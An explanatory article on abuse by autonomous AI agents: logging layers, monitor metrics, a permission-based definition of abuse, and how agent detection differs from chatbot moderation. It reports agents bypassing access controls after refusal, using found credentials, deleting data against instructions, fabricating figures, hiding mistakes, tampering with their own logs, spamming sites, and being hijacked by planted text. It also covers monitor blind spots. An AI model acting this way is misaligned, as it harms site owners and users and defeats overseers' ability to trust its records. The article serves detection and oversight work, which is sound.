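# Abuse by autonomous AI agents: what counts as abuse and how monitors detect it

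## What is an AI agent, and what record does it leave?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that turn its outputs into actions, such as running shell commands, editing files, searching the web, sending emails and querying databases. Programming is the most common use so far. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, software engineering accounted for nearly half of about a million tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

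Agent abuse is harmful or unauthorised action by an AI agent, whatever its cause. A user may direct the agent to do harm, text planted in a web page or an email may redirect it, or the agent may exceed its permissions while pursuing a legitimate task. A person seldom sees every step of a run as it happens, so detection depends mostly on the records the run leaves.

### The loop

A language model on its own turns text into text. Engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in software called a harness or scaffold. The harness sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either text or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses its next step. This loop continues until the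 model produces a final answer, the run hits a limit on time or length, or a person interrupts it.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt from one such run, in which the agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. The agent first read the file and a set of instructions that came with the task. The output was truncated, so it next listed only the entries and their titles. Three of the 27 looked generic, and on closer inspection their DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles, had implausible prefixes. The agent wrote a few lines of code to look titles up in Crossref, a registry of publications, and found only loose matches for the three suspect entries. It tried two web search engines and got nothing usable, then ran a Google Scholar script that failed because a component was missing. It then wrote the three titles to an answer file,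 and the answer passed all nine of the task's tests. Nobody had planned this sequence in advance, and most steps depended on what the previous one returned.

When the model writes a command to delete a directory, nothing is deleted until the harness executes the command, so the harness is a natural place to record or block actions. What a command can affect depends on the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions the harness can use. An agent on someone's own machine typically runs with that person's privileges, as Bühler and colleagues note, and can open whatever that person can.

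Permissions are the rules about which actions the harness carries out without asking, and they should be narrower than the agent's credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, makes the user approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that newer users turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. An agent whose credentials let it do more than its user has permitted can overstep without breaking into anything.

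### How long agents work unattended

METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, publishes the most widely cited estimates of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated on May 8, 2026, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 60.6 hours), according to the copy of METR's data in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

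The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent spends working alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours would usually take a successful agent much less.

Actual running times in Claude Code are shorter still. Anthropic measured the time from when the agent starts work to when it stops, and found a median of around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These figures cover interactive sessions in a single product, and they are nine months old. Even so, they suggest that the number of steps an agent takes makes human supervision difficult more than the length of time it runs. In Anthropic's wider sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared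 with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

### The layers of the record

The action log is the ordered record of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, with its reasoning where the software keeps it. The whole sequence of steps in one run, as someone reconstructs it from the log, is the trajectory. A single entry can be very short. This one comes from Bühler and colleagues:

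```
tool=bash   cmd=scripts/sync_cache.sh   exit=0
```

The first field names the tool, here a command shell. The second holds the argument the model supplied, here a script to run. The third is the result code, where zero means the script finished without reporting an error. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software records, describes a fuller format, with fields for a call identifier, the content the tool returned and the type of any error. A companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, adds the agent's name and version and a conversation identifier, which lets a reader of the log group entries from the same conversation. Both documents are still in development.

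The **request and messages** layer contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests and the agent's replies. It is the best evidence of what the agent had permission to do, and without this layer no one can judge whether the agent exceeded that permission. It may not show the user's real purpose, since a user with a harmful aim can state a harmless one. The business that operates the agent can keep this layer, and the model provider also receives it because the model has to read the conversation so far at every step.

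**Tool calls and results** show an investigator what the agent attempted and what came back, including any planted text in a web page or an email. But each entry records only one action, even if that action triggered many others. In the bibliography run, the Crossref lookup was a single entry in the trajectory, but the code connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles.

The operator of the harness has the most complete version of this layer. A model provider may see much less. Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests from its business customers into sessions, so it analysed those customers' tool calls one at a time. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. In Claude Code, its own product, it could follow whole sessions.

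**Chain of thought** is the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. It can show an apparent reason for a command, which the command alone may not, and some monitors rely on it heavily. Bühler and colleagues point out that some providers return it only in encrypted form, so their customers can see the model's actions but not its reasoning. Even when the text is readable, it is weaker evidence than a record from an independent source, because the model under suspicion wrote it.

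The operating system can record file access and network traffic without relying on the agent's own log. AgentSpy runs an agent inside an isolated virtual machine and logs its system calls, the requests a program makes to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. The researchers designed the script in the entry above to upload the user's private SSH keys (which prove the user's identity to other computers) to an outside server and then run the check that the task called for. The action log shows only one successful command, while the system-level record shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to `drop.example.net`.

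This layer does not record why an action happened. An upload that the user requested and one that a planted instruction caused can produce the same system calls, and only the conversation distinguishes them. If the traffic is encrypted, a record of connections also shows the destination but not the content. Whoever controls the machine, whether the user, an employer or a cloud host, controls this evidence. The model provider normally has none of it unless it also runs the machine.

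AgentSpy is a tool for test runs. For agents in live service, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a watcher process that collects similar evidence on programs, scripts and software libraries while the agent works. The watcher analyses this evidence in memory and stores nothing unless it identifies an incident. This is good for privacy, but if the watcher misses an abusive run, it keeps no evidence that someone could review later.

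**Identity and cloud audit logs.** The services an agent uses keep their own records of which account made each request, what the request was for and which resource it involved. Google Cloud runs detectors over its identity logs and the logs of its database services, BigQuery and Cloud SQL, to find, for example, an agent that exports a database to a publicly accessible storage area, or an agent's account that looks up its own permissions. Because the cloud provider generates these logs, a gap in the agent's own log does not affect them. But they don't contain the reason for an action, and if the agent works under a person's login, the account name does not show which of the two acted. The customer's administrators can read these logs, but an outside researcher or the model's developer usually cannot.

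In practice, much of this is missing because logging software omits it by default. OpenTelemetry advises against recording instructions, messages, outputs, tool arguments or tool results unless the operator opts in, citing privacy, regulation and storage cost. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code doesn't export traces by default, and once an administrator turns them on, they still redact prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs until someone changes further settings. A record of a tool result includes the tool's name, its duration and whether it succeeded, according to Spencer Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic. Under such defaults, the entry above would show little more than that a shell command ran without error, and no monitor could find the stolen keys in it.

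Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, sends a log of events to a collector that the customer runs. Each event carries an identifier that links it to the prompt that triggered it. Anthropic warns that the events' sequence numbers restart when an idle session resumes, so an analyst who sorts by them alone will put the events in the wrong order. The log also records each permission decision, which helps the analyst distinguish actions that someone approved from those that went through without anyone's approval.

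### Flags, and how to count them

A monitor is a separate system that reads the agent's log and scores how suspicious it is. It may use fixed rules or a second language model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the log it sees, when it gives a score, and how it arrives at the score. The paper's monitors score from 1 to 10. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags the run the first time a score reaches it. A flagged run needs review and may turn out to contain no abuse.

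The counts below are invented. They describe a monitor that has read 1,100 runs and, for simplicity, gives only three different scores.

| Highest score in the run | Abusive runs | Legitimate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 150 |
| 2 | 20 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 9. Recall, the share of abusive runs that the monitor flags, is 60 of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of legitimate runs that it flags, is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Precision, the share of flagged runs that are abusive, is 60 of 110, or about 55%.

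Lowering the threshold to 5 raises recall to 80%, but it also raises the false-positive rate to 20% and cuts precision to 80 of 280, about 29%. Any monitor can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall means little without the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues report recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%, because an operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small part of legitimate traffic. They avoid scores that depend on how common abuse is in the test set, because a benchmark contains far more abuse than real traffic does. Precision is one such score, since it falls as abuse becomes rarer.

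AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so it can be used to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random abusive run scores above a random legitimate one, with a tie counting as half. The runs in the table form 100,000 such pairs. The abusive run scores higher in 73,000 of them and ties in 22,000, so the AUC is (73,000 + 11,000) / 100,000, or 0.84. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

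A high AUC can overstate how useful a monitor is. AUC covers every threshold, including those that would flag more runs than anyone could review, and two monitors with the same AUC may perform quite differently at the strict thresholds an operator has to use. Pramod and colleagues also object that both AUC and recall count a flag the same wherever it falls in the run, even if the agent has already sent the stolen data.

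## Which behaviours by an agent count as abuse?

In the invented counts above, the runs were already sorted into abusive and legitimate, but no shared standard exists for sorting them. In September 2026, investigators found that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites unprompted, and people immediately disagreed about what to call it. Reuters quoted Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, who considered the tampering with one German wiki a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, wrote that similar activity on other sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, OpenAI described the wiki case as a misalignment incident. Yet in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit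 rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, a company spokesperson used the phrase "lower-severity abuse such as spam-like activity".

How a team defines abuse affects a monitor's measured performance. If a monitor flags a run in which an agent made unrequested wiki posts, the flag raises recall when the team labels the run abusive and counts as a false positive when the team labels it legitimate.

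### A definition from permission and harm

A workable definition can start from permission. An act by an agent is abuse if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. The act needed the permission of the user, of the operator who deployed the agent, or of the owner of the affected system, and one of them had not given it.
2. The law or the model provider's rules forbid the result, whoever agreed to it.

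The user sets the task, the operator puts the agent into service, and the owner runs whatever the act affects. A programmer who runs an agent on her own laptop is all three. In a training run or a test, the developer is usually both user and operator, but an outside website still has its own owner, and neither the user nor the operator can consent for that owner. The second condition covers cases where the agent has all the permission it needs. For example, someone who has an agent write ransomware on his own computer has the right to let it use the files there.

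People usually give permission implicitly. The owner of a public website permits visitors to read its pages at an ordinary rate, and the owner of a wiki that anyone can edit permits contributions to the wiki, but not writing of any kind. The moderator of the German site, DseWiki, made this limit explicit. According to Willison's timeline, agents began posting lists of links there on May 24, the moderator cleaned them up on June 2, and agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. Even if the open editing policy implied permission for such posts in May, the moderator had withdrawn it by cleaning them up before the June 16 edits began.

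Permission to use data also covers only certain purposes. Exame's *Fora de controle?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research agents shared links to 53 images from ChatGPT users with outside image-hosting sites. OpenAI says the images were anonymised and the users had agreed to their use in training or evaluating models. The users had not agreed to publication, so the agents exceeded what the users had permitted, even though OpenAI held the images legitimately.

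An act can meet the first condition without causing harm. If the definition required harm, it would exclude an agent that opens a colleague's private mail and does nothing further, and investigators would often have to wait for the consequences before deciding whether an act was abuse. Harm is more useful for judging how severe the abuse was. Without a harm requirement, many trivial acts qualify, so a count of abusive runs means little unless severity is recorded with it.

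Ordinary mistakes fall outside the definition. An agent that misreads a table and reports the wrong figure has done permitted work badly.

The weakness is that the first condition depends on a boundary that often nobody has defined. Chetan Arora, who works on software and cybersecurity at Monash University, calls it the "delegated-autonomy boundary", the point at which an agent exceeds the authority it was given. He told The Indian Express that "a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against" and that many organisations deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do. If the instructions don't cover an action, a reviewer has to judge it by what the user would reasonably have expected, and two reviewers may reasonably differ.

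### Misuse, hijacking and overreach

The definition says nothing about why the agent acted. There are three broad causes, and they call for different remedies.

In user-directed misuse, a person deliberately uses the agent for a harmful purpose. OpenAI has reported on such people for two years. The latest report cited here, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), notes that they typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and rarely use only one platform. A model provider may therefore have records of only one part of a scheme, and that part may look harmless.

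In hijacking, text planted by an outsider redirects the agent, and the user is one of the victims. *AgentDoG* (2026), a taxonomy and monitoring system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists several places where such text can appear: a web page, document or screenshot that the agent views, a tool's description, or a tool's output. It lists malicious tools separately. The script in the previous section that uploaded the user's SSH keys is an example of a malicious tool. The agent ran it because the task called for it, without being redirected by planted text, but an outsider who supplied such a script would be just as responsible for the theft.

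Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds its permissions on a legitimate task, and it can happen without anyone intending harm. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* describes two forms, continuing after someone tells the agent to stop and moving beyond its intended authority. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* attributes such behaviour to training that rewards models for completing tasks, which leads agents to look for ways round obstacles. Zenity, which researches and sells security for agents, offers this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody can establish the cause of a particular incident without the full trajectory, including the instructions and tool results.

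The causes can be hard to tell apart, as in one of six cases that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work so that they can continue in a fresh context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model put unrelated instructions into these summaries, including instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. This would look like hijacking to a reviewer who saw only the later window, because the agent had received instructions that no user wrote. But no outsider had inserted them, so this was a form of overreach, and the evidence for that is in the earlier window.

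### What agents have done

Most of the cases below involve OpenAI's agents, mainly because OpenAI and the researchers who trace its agents have published a great deal since the summer. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how other developers' agents behave.

Using credentials that the agent finds is among the best-documented behaviours. Programs identify themselves to online services with API keys, which work much like passwords. People sometimes publish these keys by accident, which does not give others permission to use them. In another case that IT-Online reports, a model had to answer a routine question about earnings in a California county. It searched public repositories for exposed keys, found one and used it without authorisation. The New York Times, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *What Also Happened*, reported that OpenAI's technology also pulled data from the US Census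 Bureau's website using login credentials it had found online.

Other agents have got around access limits without a key. Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, traced activity between March and September 20 on 55 websites, including the FBI's crime data explorer and the Mayo Clinic's site. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the records show attempts to find exposed configuration files, create accounts and send requests through third-party services. Most of the data the agents collected was public.

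Exfiltration means moving data out of the place where its owner keeps it. It can happen for mundane reasons. A user asked an unreleased OpenAI model for the names of lakes larger than five million square metres, and the model found the correct answer with a short program. Its instructions required a citation that a browser could open, so it uploaded its file to the internet and cited that, without asking the user. The upload hardly mattered because the file only listed lakes, but uploading a payroll file for the same reason would be a serious leak.

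Destructive changes are the clearest cases for the person affected. Zenity Labs cites an agent that deleted the entire database of a company, PocketOS, while trying to fix a credentials mismatch during routine work. It also cites OpenClaw, an agent that deleted the mailbox of a Meta security researcher who had told it to confirm with her before deleting anything. The second case is easier to judge because her instruction was explicit and would be in the log.

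Agents have also posted material that nobody asked for. A coding agent wrote an article shaming a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, after he rejected its contribution, which harmed his reputation. According to Fortune (2026), agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki over roughly two months. Those edits mainly harmed the moderator who had to clean them up.

Fraud and spam at scale usually start with a user. AkiraBot, which the security firm SentinelOne described in 2025, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to generate text for messages that it left on other people's websites to promote a dubious search-ranking service. Futurism reports that it tried about 420,000 sites and got through to about 80,000, or 19%. AkiraBot was closer to a conventional spam program that uses a language model than to an agent that chooses its own steps, but an agent with a browser could do the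 same work with less programming.

An agent can deceive its user about its work without involving any outside system. In the California case, the key did not produce the figures, so the model made them up and presented them as data from the requested source. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many instances of the model wrote instructions into their task summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. Some of these instructions were to invent missing historical data and not disclose it. A fabricated figure differs from a mistaken one in that the agent's own record shows the figure had no source. The user's permission to do research does not extend to presenting invented data as real.

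Many products run several agents together on purpose, so coordination becomes abuse only when the agents open a channel their operator has not approved. OpenAI's models used one of the company's internal software repositories as a message board, exchanging requests and replies between separate training samples while they searched unsuccessfully for missing input files. The material shared on DseWiki included tips on cheating and hacking.

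Tampering with records is a separate offence from whatever the records describe. Roughly one in five of the agents involved in July's intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, tried to tamper with their own activity records, according to The Indian Express. An investigator who finds one altered entry has reason to doubt the rest of that log and needs evidence from a machine the agent could not write to.

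A run can contain several of these behaviours. The California run contained at least two, the unauthorised use of a key and the fabrication. A monitor that allowed only one label per run would record only one of them.

### Two published taxonomies

On September 25 OpenAI sorted its agents' activity on outside systems into five categories, which MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists:

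- bypassing access controls
- using publicly exposed credentials
- query or command injection, in which the agent enters instructions into a website or service
- reaching runtime internals, the inner parts of running software, outside its intended access
- "agent spam", in which models post information to third-party sites

OpenAI drew up these categories while notifying the affected organisations. Its criteria for notification were that a model may have bypassed security controls, may have impaired a service, or had otherwise badly affected a third party. The categories would therefore not cover behaviour that harms the user rather than a third party, such as deleting the mailbox or inventing the earnings figures.

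The boundaries of the listed behaviours are uncertain. For example, MeriTalk describes agent spam as posting that may alter information on a site and require clean-up, while Exame describes it as an excessive volume of requests or automated content. An agent that sends thousands of queries but posts nothing is spamming by Exame's description but not by MeriTalk's.

*AgentDoG* starts from an objection to flat lists of this kind. Earlier taxonomies, it argues, put prompt injection and unauthorised access side by side as though they were alternatives, when the first is a source of risk and the second is something that follows from it. A hijacked agent can do both. *AgentDoG* therefore gives each case a label on three separate dimensions:

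| Dimension | What it records | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Where the risk came from | 8 | Malicious user instruction, indirect prompt injection, internal failure |
| Failure mode | How the agent went wrong | 11 | Over-privileged action, improper tool use, unauthorised disclosure |
| Real-world harm | What damage resulted | 10 | Privacy, financial, security, reputational |

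The risk sources map fairly well onto misuse, hijacking and overreach. They also include unreliable information, where an agent acts on something outdated or wrong that nobody planted. The California run's risk source would be "internal failure". Its failure modes would be an over-privileged action for the key and misleading information for the invented figures. The harm from the key would be a security harm, and a user who relied on the figures could suffer a different harm.

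Classifying behaviour along several dimensions is more informative than using a single label, and it lets an analyst ask how often planted text leads to financial loss. But the dimensions overlap more than the scheme suggests. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a failure mode a few pages later. Some of its categories are also wider than abuse. One failure mode, for example, covers an agent that completes a task correctly but wastes money on computing. The scheme also has no dimension for permission. Its description of over-privileged actions mentions user consent, but an analyst cannot record that the user agreed and the website's owner did not, which is the usual situation when a person directs an agent against somebody else's system.

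### One file read in four contexts

An invented example shows why the act alone is seldom enough. Suppose an agent working in a company's code repository produces this entry in its action log:

```
tool=bash   cmd="cat deploy.env"   exit=0
```

The command prints a configuration file containing the password for the company's customer database. The user is a contractor. The company operates the agent and owns the database, and its rules let the agent read project files when a task calls for it.

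| Context | Missing permission | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks why the application cannot connect to the database, and the file holds the connection settings | None | Legitimate |
| The user asks for a report on public sales figures. A website refuses the agent, which opens the file to look for a password that might work | The user's and the company's | Abuse by overreach |
| The user asks for help installing a library. Its web page contains planted text telling the agent to copy the file into a public bug report | The user's and the company's | Abuse by hijacking |
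| The user asks the agent to collect passwords so that he can copy the customer database and sell it | The company's | Abuse by user-directed misuse |

The log entry is identical each time. A reviewer needs the user's request and the refusal just before the read to tell the first context from the second. For the third, the reviewer needs the text of the web page, so the log must include tool results. The fourth context is obvious if the contractor states his purpose. If he claims to be checking the connection settings, his conversation looks like the first context, and the evidence comes when someone later uses the password to copy customer records.

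In the second and third contexts, the agent has not yet sent anything. The read already counts as abuse, because the company allowed it only for tasks that needed it. A monitor that waited for the upload would have much clearer evidence of abuse, but would be too late to protect the password.

### Cases near the line

An OpenAI agent was asked to compile publicly available data on medical spending. It tried to get the data from the Australian Medicare website, and when it was refused by one route, it tried another. Arora told The Indian Express that a monitor should treat "was denied access, then tried a different way again" as a red flag.

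That is a sound reason to review the run, but as a definition of abuse it would cover too much, because agents fail and retry constantly. The bibliography agent in the previous section tried one search service after another until it ran out, and nobody had forbidden any of them. Whether a retry is abuse depends on what the refusal meant and what the second route was. If a website's programming interface rejects a request and the agent downloads the same table from the site's public download page, it is using a route the owner offers to everyone. If the agent instead gets past the control that refused it, it is acting against the owner's decision. OpenAI has disclosed the Medicare access as unauthorised, which puts it in the second category. The case is less serious because the agent was looking for public data, but the agent still lacked permission.

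Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher, found that agents had queried UN Trade and Development's (UNCTAD) public data portal more than 16,000 times between April 13 and June 19, 2026. He considered it highly likely that the agents were OpenAI's. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* notes that nobody has confirmed this, though OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had offered to brief the UN. Howard-Jones could not fully establish what the agents' tasks had been, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*.

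When the site's filter began to block the agents, they found a way past it and ended up using a method that the site's operators had not allowed. This is stronger evidence of abuse than the number of queries, which drew the headlines. Spread evenly over 68 days, 16,000 queries come to about 235 a day, or one every six minutes. Bursts could still have strained the site, but a UNCTAD spokeswoman said that it kept working and that no confidential information was compromised. She nevertheless called the episode "an extremely worrying fundamental breakdown in AI containment", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents bombarded the United Nations with aggressive tactics*.

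Alex Stamos, who lectures on cybersecurity at Stanford University, described this as "borderline for what I would call hacking". In Clubic's *Des agents d’OpenAI ont tenté de contourner les protections d’un site*, he preferred to call it very aggressive data scraping and extraction. TechRadar explains that the activity has not been deemed a hack because the data and the API keys involved were public. That may settle whether it was hacking, but not whether the site's owner had agreed to it. The reasoning is also in tension with OpenAI's own list of misaligned activity, which includes the use of exposed credentials as a category. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI told TechCrunch it regards excessive querying as one of its "lower-risk cases". Low-severity abuse seems the right description, and it is compatible with Stamos's doubt because hacking is a narrower term.

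Reward hacking is getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose an agent in a programming test finds the answer file in its own isolated workspace and copies the answer. If the rules forbade opening that file, the act is abuse because it broke the operator's terms, even though it damaged only the test results. If the rules did not address this, the agent exploited a badly designed test. It deceives the designers only if it then claims to have solved the problem itself.

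PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that agents restricted from posting on the web during a test used more than ten outside sites, including old wikis and text-storage services, to communicate as they worked to cheat. This went well beyond breaking the rules of the test, because the agents also used sites whose owners had no part in it. Calling all of this cheating would cover the loss to OpenAI but leave out the loss to the site owners.

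### Abuse, misalignment or misconfiguration

Some of those involved would object to calling any of these unintended acts abuse, because the word suggests an abuser and, in a case of overreach, nobody wanted the result. Calling an act "misalignment" attributes the problem to the model, whose behaviour departs from what people instructed or intended, while "misconfiguration" means that somebody set up the environment badly.

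One evaluation supports both of those descriptions. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, ran it on an OpenAI model that had internet access it should not have had. OpenAI stressed that the access came from a misconfiguration, not a sophisticated escape, and that the model appeared to exploit a basic vulnerability in a real website. The model then found and used credentials to operate that site. The misconfiguration did not make this use of credentials permissible, because the website's owner had not volunteered as a target. One could fairly argue, though, that a model told to attack practice targets cannot be expected to recognise a real one left within reach.

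The labels also affect outsiders. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, with a conventional response process and public disclosure the next day. It saw the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment that its research had already documented. That activity had nearly ended by June 22, and the public learned of it from Reuters on September 4. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the breach primarily as a security issue and now attributes it to models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

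For someone reading logs, a definition of abuse based on acts and permissions is easier to apply than one based on intent or misalignment. A log shows that an agent used a key and may show that nobody approved it, but it does not reliably show intent, and the agent may have no intention in the ordinary sense. Defining abuse as misalignment also leaves out an agent that follows a criminal's instructions perfectly. Recording the abusive act first and its cause separately is more useful, because the cause determines who has to fix what.

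The serious objection to such a broad definition is that it inflates the count of abuse with trivial incidents. In one incident that OpenAI confirmed, its agents shared public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website on an online forum. thezvi dismisses this as nothing at all, and on the known facts the agency lost very little. But if the forum's owner had not agreed to the posts, the definition counts the run as abuse, just as it counts the deletion of a database. Axios, which thezvi also cites, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are together examining tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Unless each incident is graded for severity, readers can't tell from that total how many are minor nuisances and how many are grave intrusions.

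## How does detecting agent abuse differ from detecting abuse by people using a chatbot?

Model providers monitored chatbots for abuse before agents were widely used. With a chatbot, the suspect is usually the user, and most of the evidence is in the conversation. Some methods for detecting abusive users also work on agents, but others are based on the assumption that a person is behind every harmful act.

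### How providers find abuse in a chatbot

In 2022 a typical moderation system judged one piece of text at a time. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, released that August, scored a text in several categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A developer could run it on prompts, replies or both, and block whatever scored too high. The score did not depend on who had written the text or what they later did with it.

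OpenAI runs an internal version of this tool on prompts, replies and uploaded files in ChatGPT, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. Its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, also lists reasoning models, blocklists, user reports, human review and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material.

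Providers also look for patterns across an account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards against cyber abuse on Astra, the company's newest flagship model. Some classifiers read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Others use context from several conversations, which makes it harder to hide a harmful project by splitting it across chats. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

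In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described violent scenarios. Human reviewers banned the account but did not refer it to the police because, as OpenAI explained in a letter to a Canadian minister, they had found no credible and imminent planning, which was the company's threshold for a referral. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The owner had opened a second account after the ban, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. The automated system had found the right account, but the reviewers had the harder job of judging from the owner's words what that person would later do.

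Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. It received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals. This 3% doesn't measure how often bans were mistaken, because the appeals amount to less than 4% of the bans and nobody knows how many of the other users had a good case. The ban total may also include people banned for using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it.

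### Acts, and the order they come in

A harmful request to a chatbot is often a violation in itself, but a harmless sentence can lead an agent to take a forbidden action. A text classifier would find nothing wrong with "Move 500 dollars to my brother's account", and a chatbot that explains how to do it causes no harm. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to browse websites and run code for its users, was not supposed to make such transfers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks of this kind in 89% of tests. To catch the remaining 11%, a monitor would have to notice the agent filling in the bank's transfer form. Monitors that rely on judging content also work badly on hijacked agents.

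Whether an agent's action is abuse can depend on the steps before it. OpenAI tests how its models behave just after auto-review, an automated check, has rejected an agent's action. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative, and fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weak configuration to get around the check. A monitor that scored each command separately could miss that the agent was retrying after a similar command had been rejected.

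Chatbot abuse can also build up over several messages, so providers read more than the latest one. But a chat user writes about half the messages, while an agent's user may write only the first request and the model and its tools produce everything after it. The bibliography agent described earlier took at least half a dozen steps after one instruction, and a monitor that read only that instruction would have missed almost everything the agent did.

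### The user's part in it

Chatbot moderation can usually treat the account holder as the person responsible. The system card for ChatGPT agent instead lists planted instructions, the agent's own mistakes and harmful user requests as separate risks, with different protections. For the first two, the agent asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, which gives a deceived or inattentive user a chance to object. OpenAI does not list confirmation as a protection against harmful requests, and it would work poorly there because a user who wants the harm will agree to the action.

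The person using an agent may not be the account holder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes extortionists who stole AI API keys during their break-ins. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Tracing that activity to the key's owner would have led to one of the extortionists' own victims. Thieves can take over chatbot accounts too, so this problem is older than agents, but a stolen key lets them run attacks under somebody else's name. OpenAI says that a flag does not establish that the user was at fault.

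Agents can also directly harm people outside the conversation, sometimes without anyone asking them to. Someone who has a chatbot write a fraudulent email still has to send it, but an agent can send it itself. In the Hugging Face breach, agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, and no malicious user was involved.

User reports help with chatbot moderation, but they are unlikely to help detect intrusions by agents, because the people harmed never see the conversation. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Anthropic's logs could show an agent collecting the data, but a customer that had never used Claude would have had to find the theft in its own records or wait for a warning. That customer might never learn which company's model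 was used.

### Time and volume

A chatbot provider can check a reply before the user sees it, and even afterwards the user usually has to act on the text before it causes harm. An agent may complete the harm during the run itself, so reviewing the log the next morning may be too late to stop it. Anthropic's September report describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer token, a kind of login key, to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, an attacker stole a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access.

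For this reason, some monitors stop the agent without waiting for a reviewer. In production, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's reasoning and actions, and these automatically halt activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, the user may get a chance to review the action and continue. A task that a business runs through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Wrongly stopping an agent can do more harm than wrongly blocking a chat reply, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in two places.

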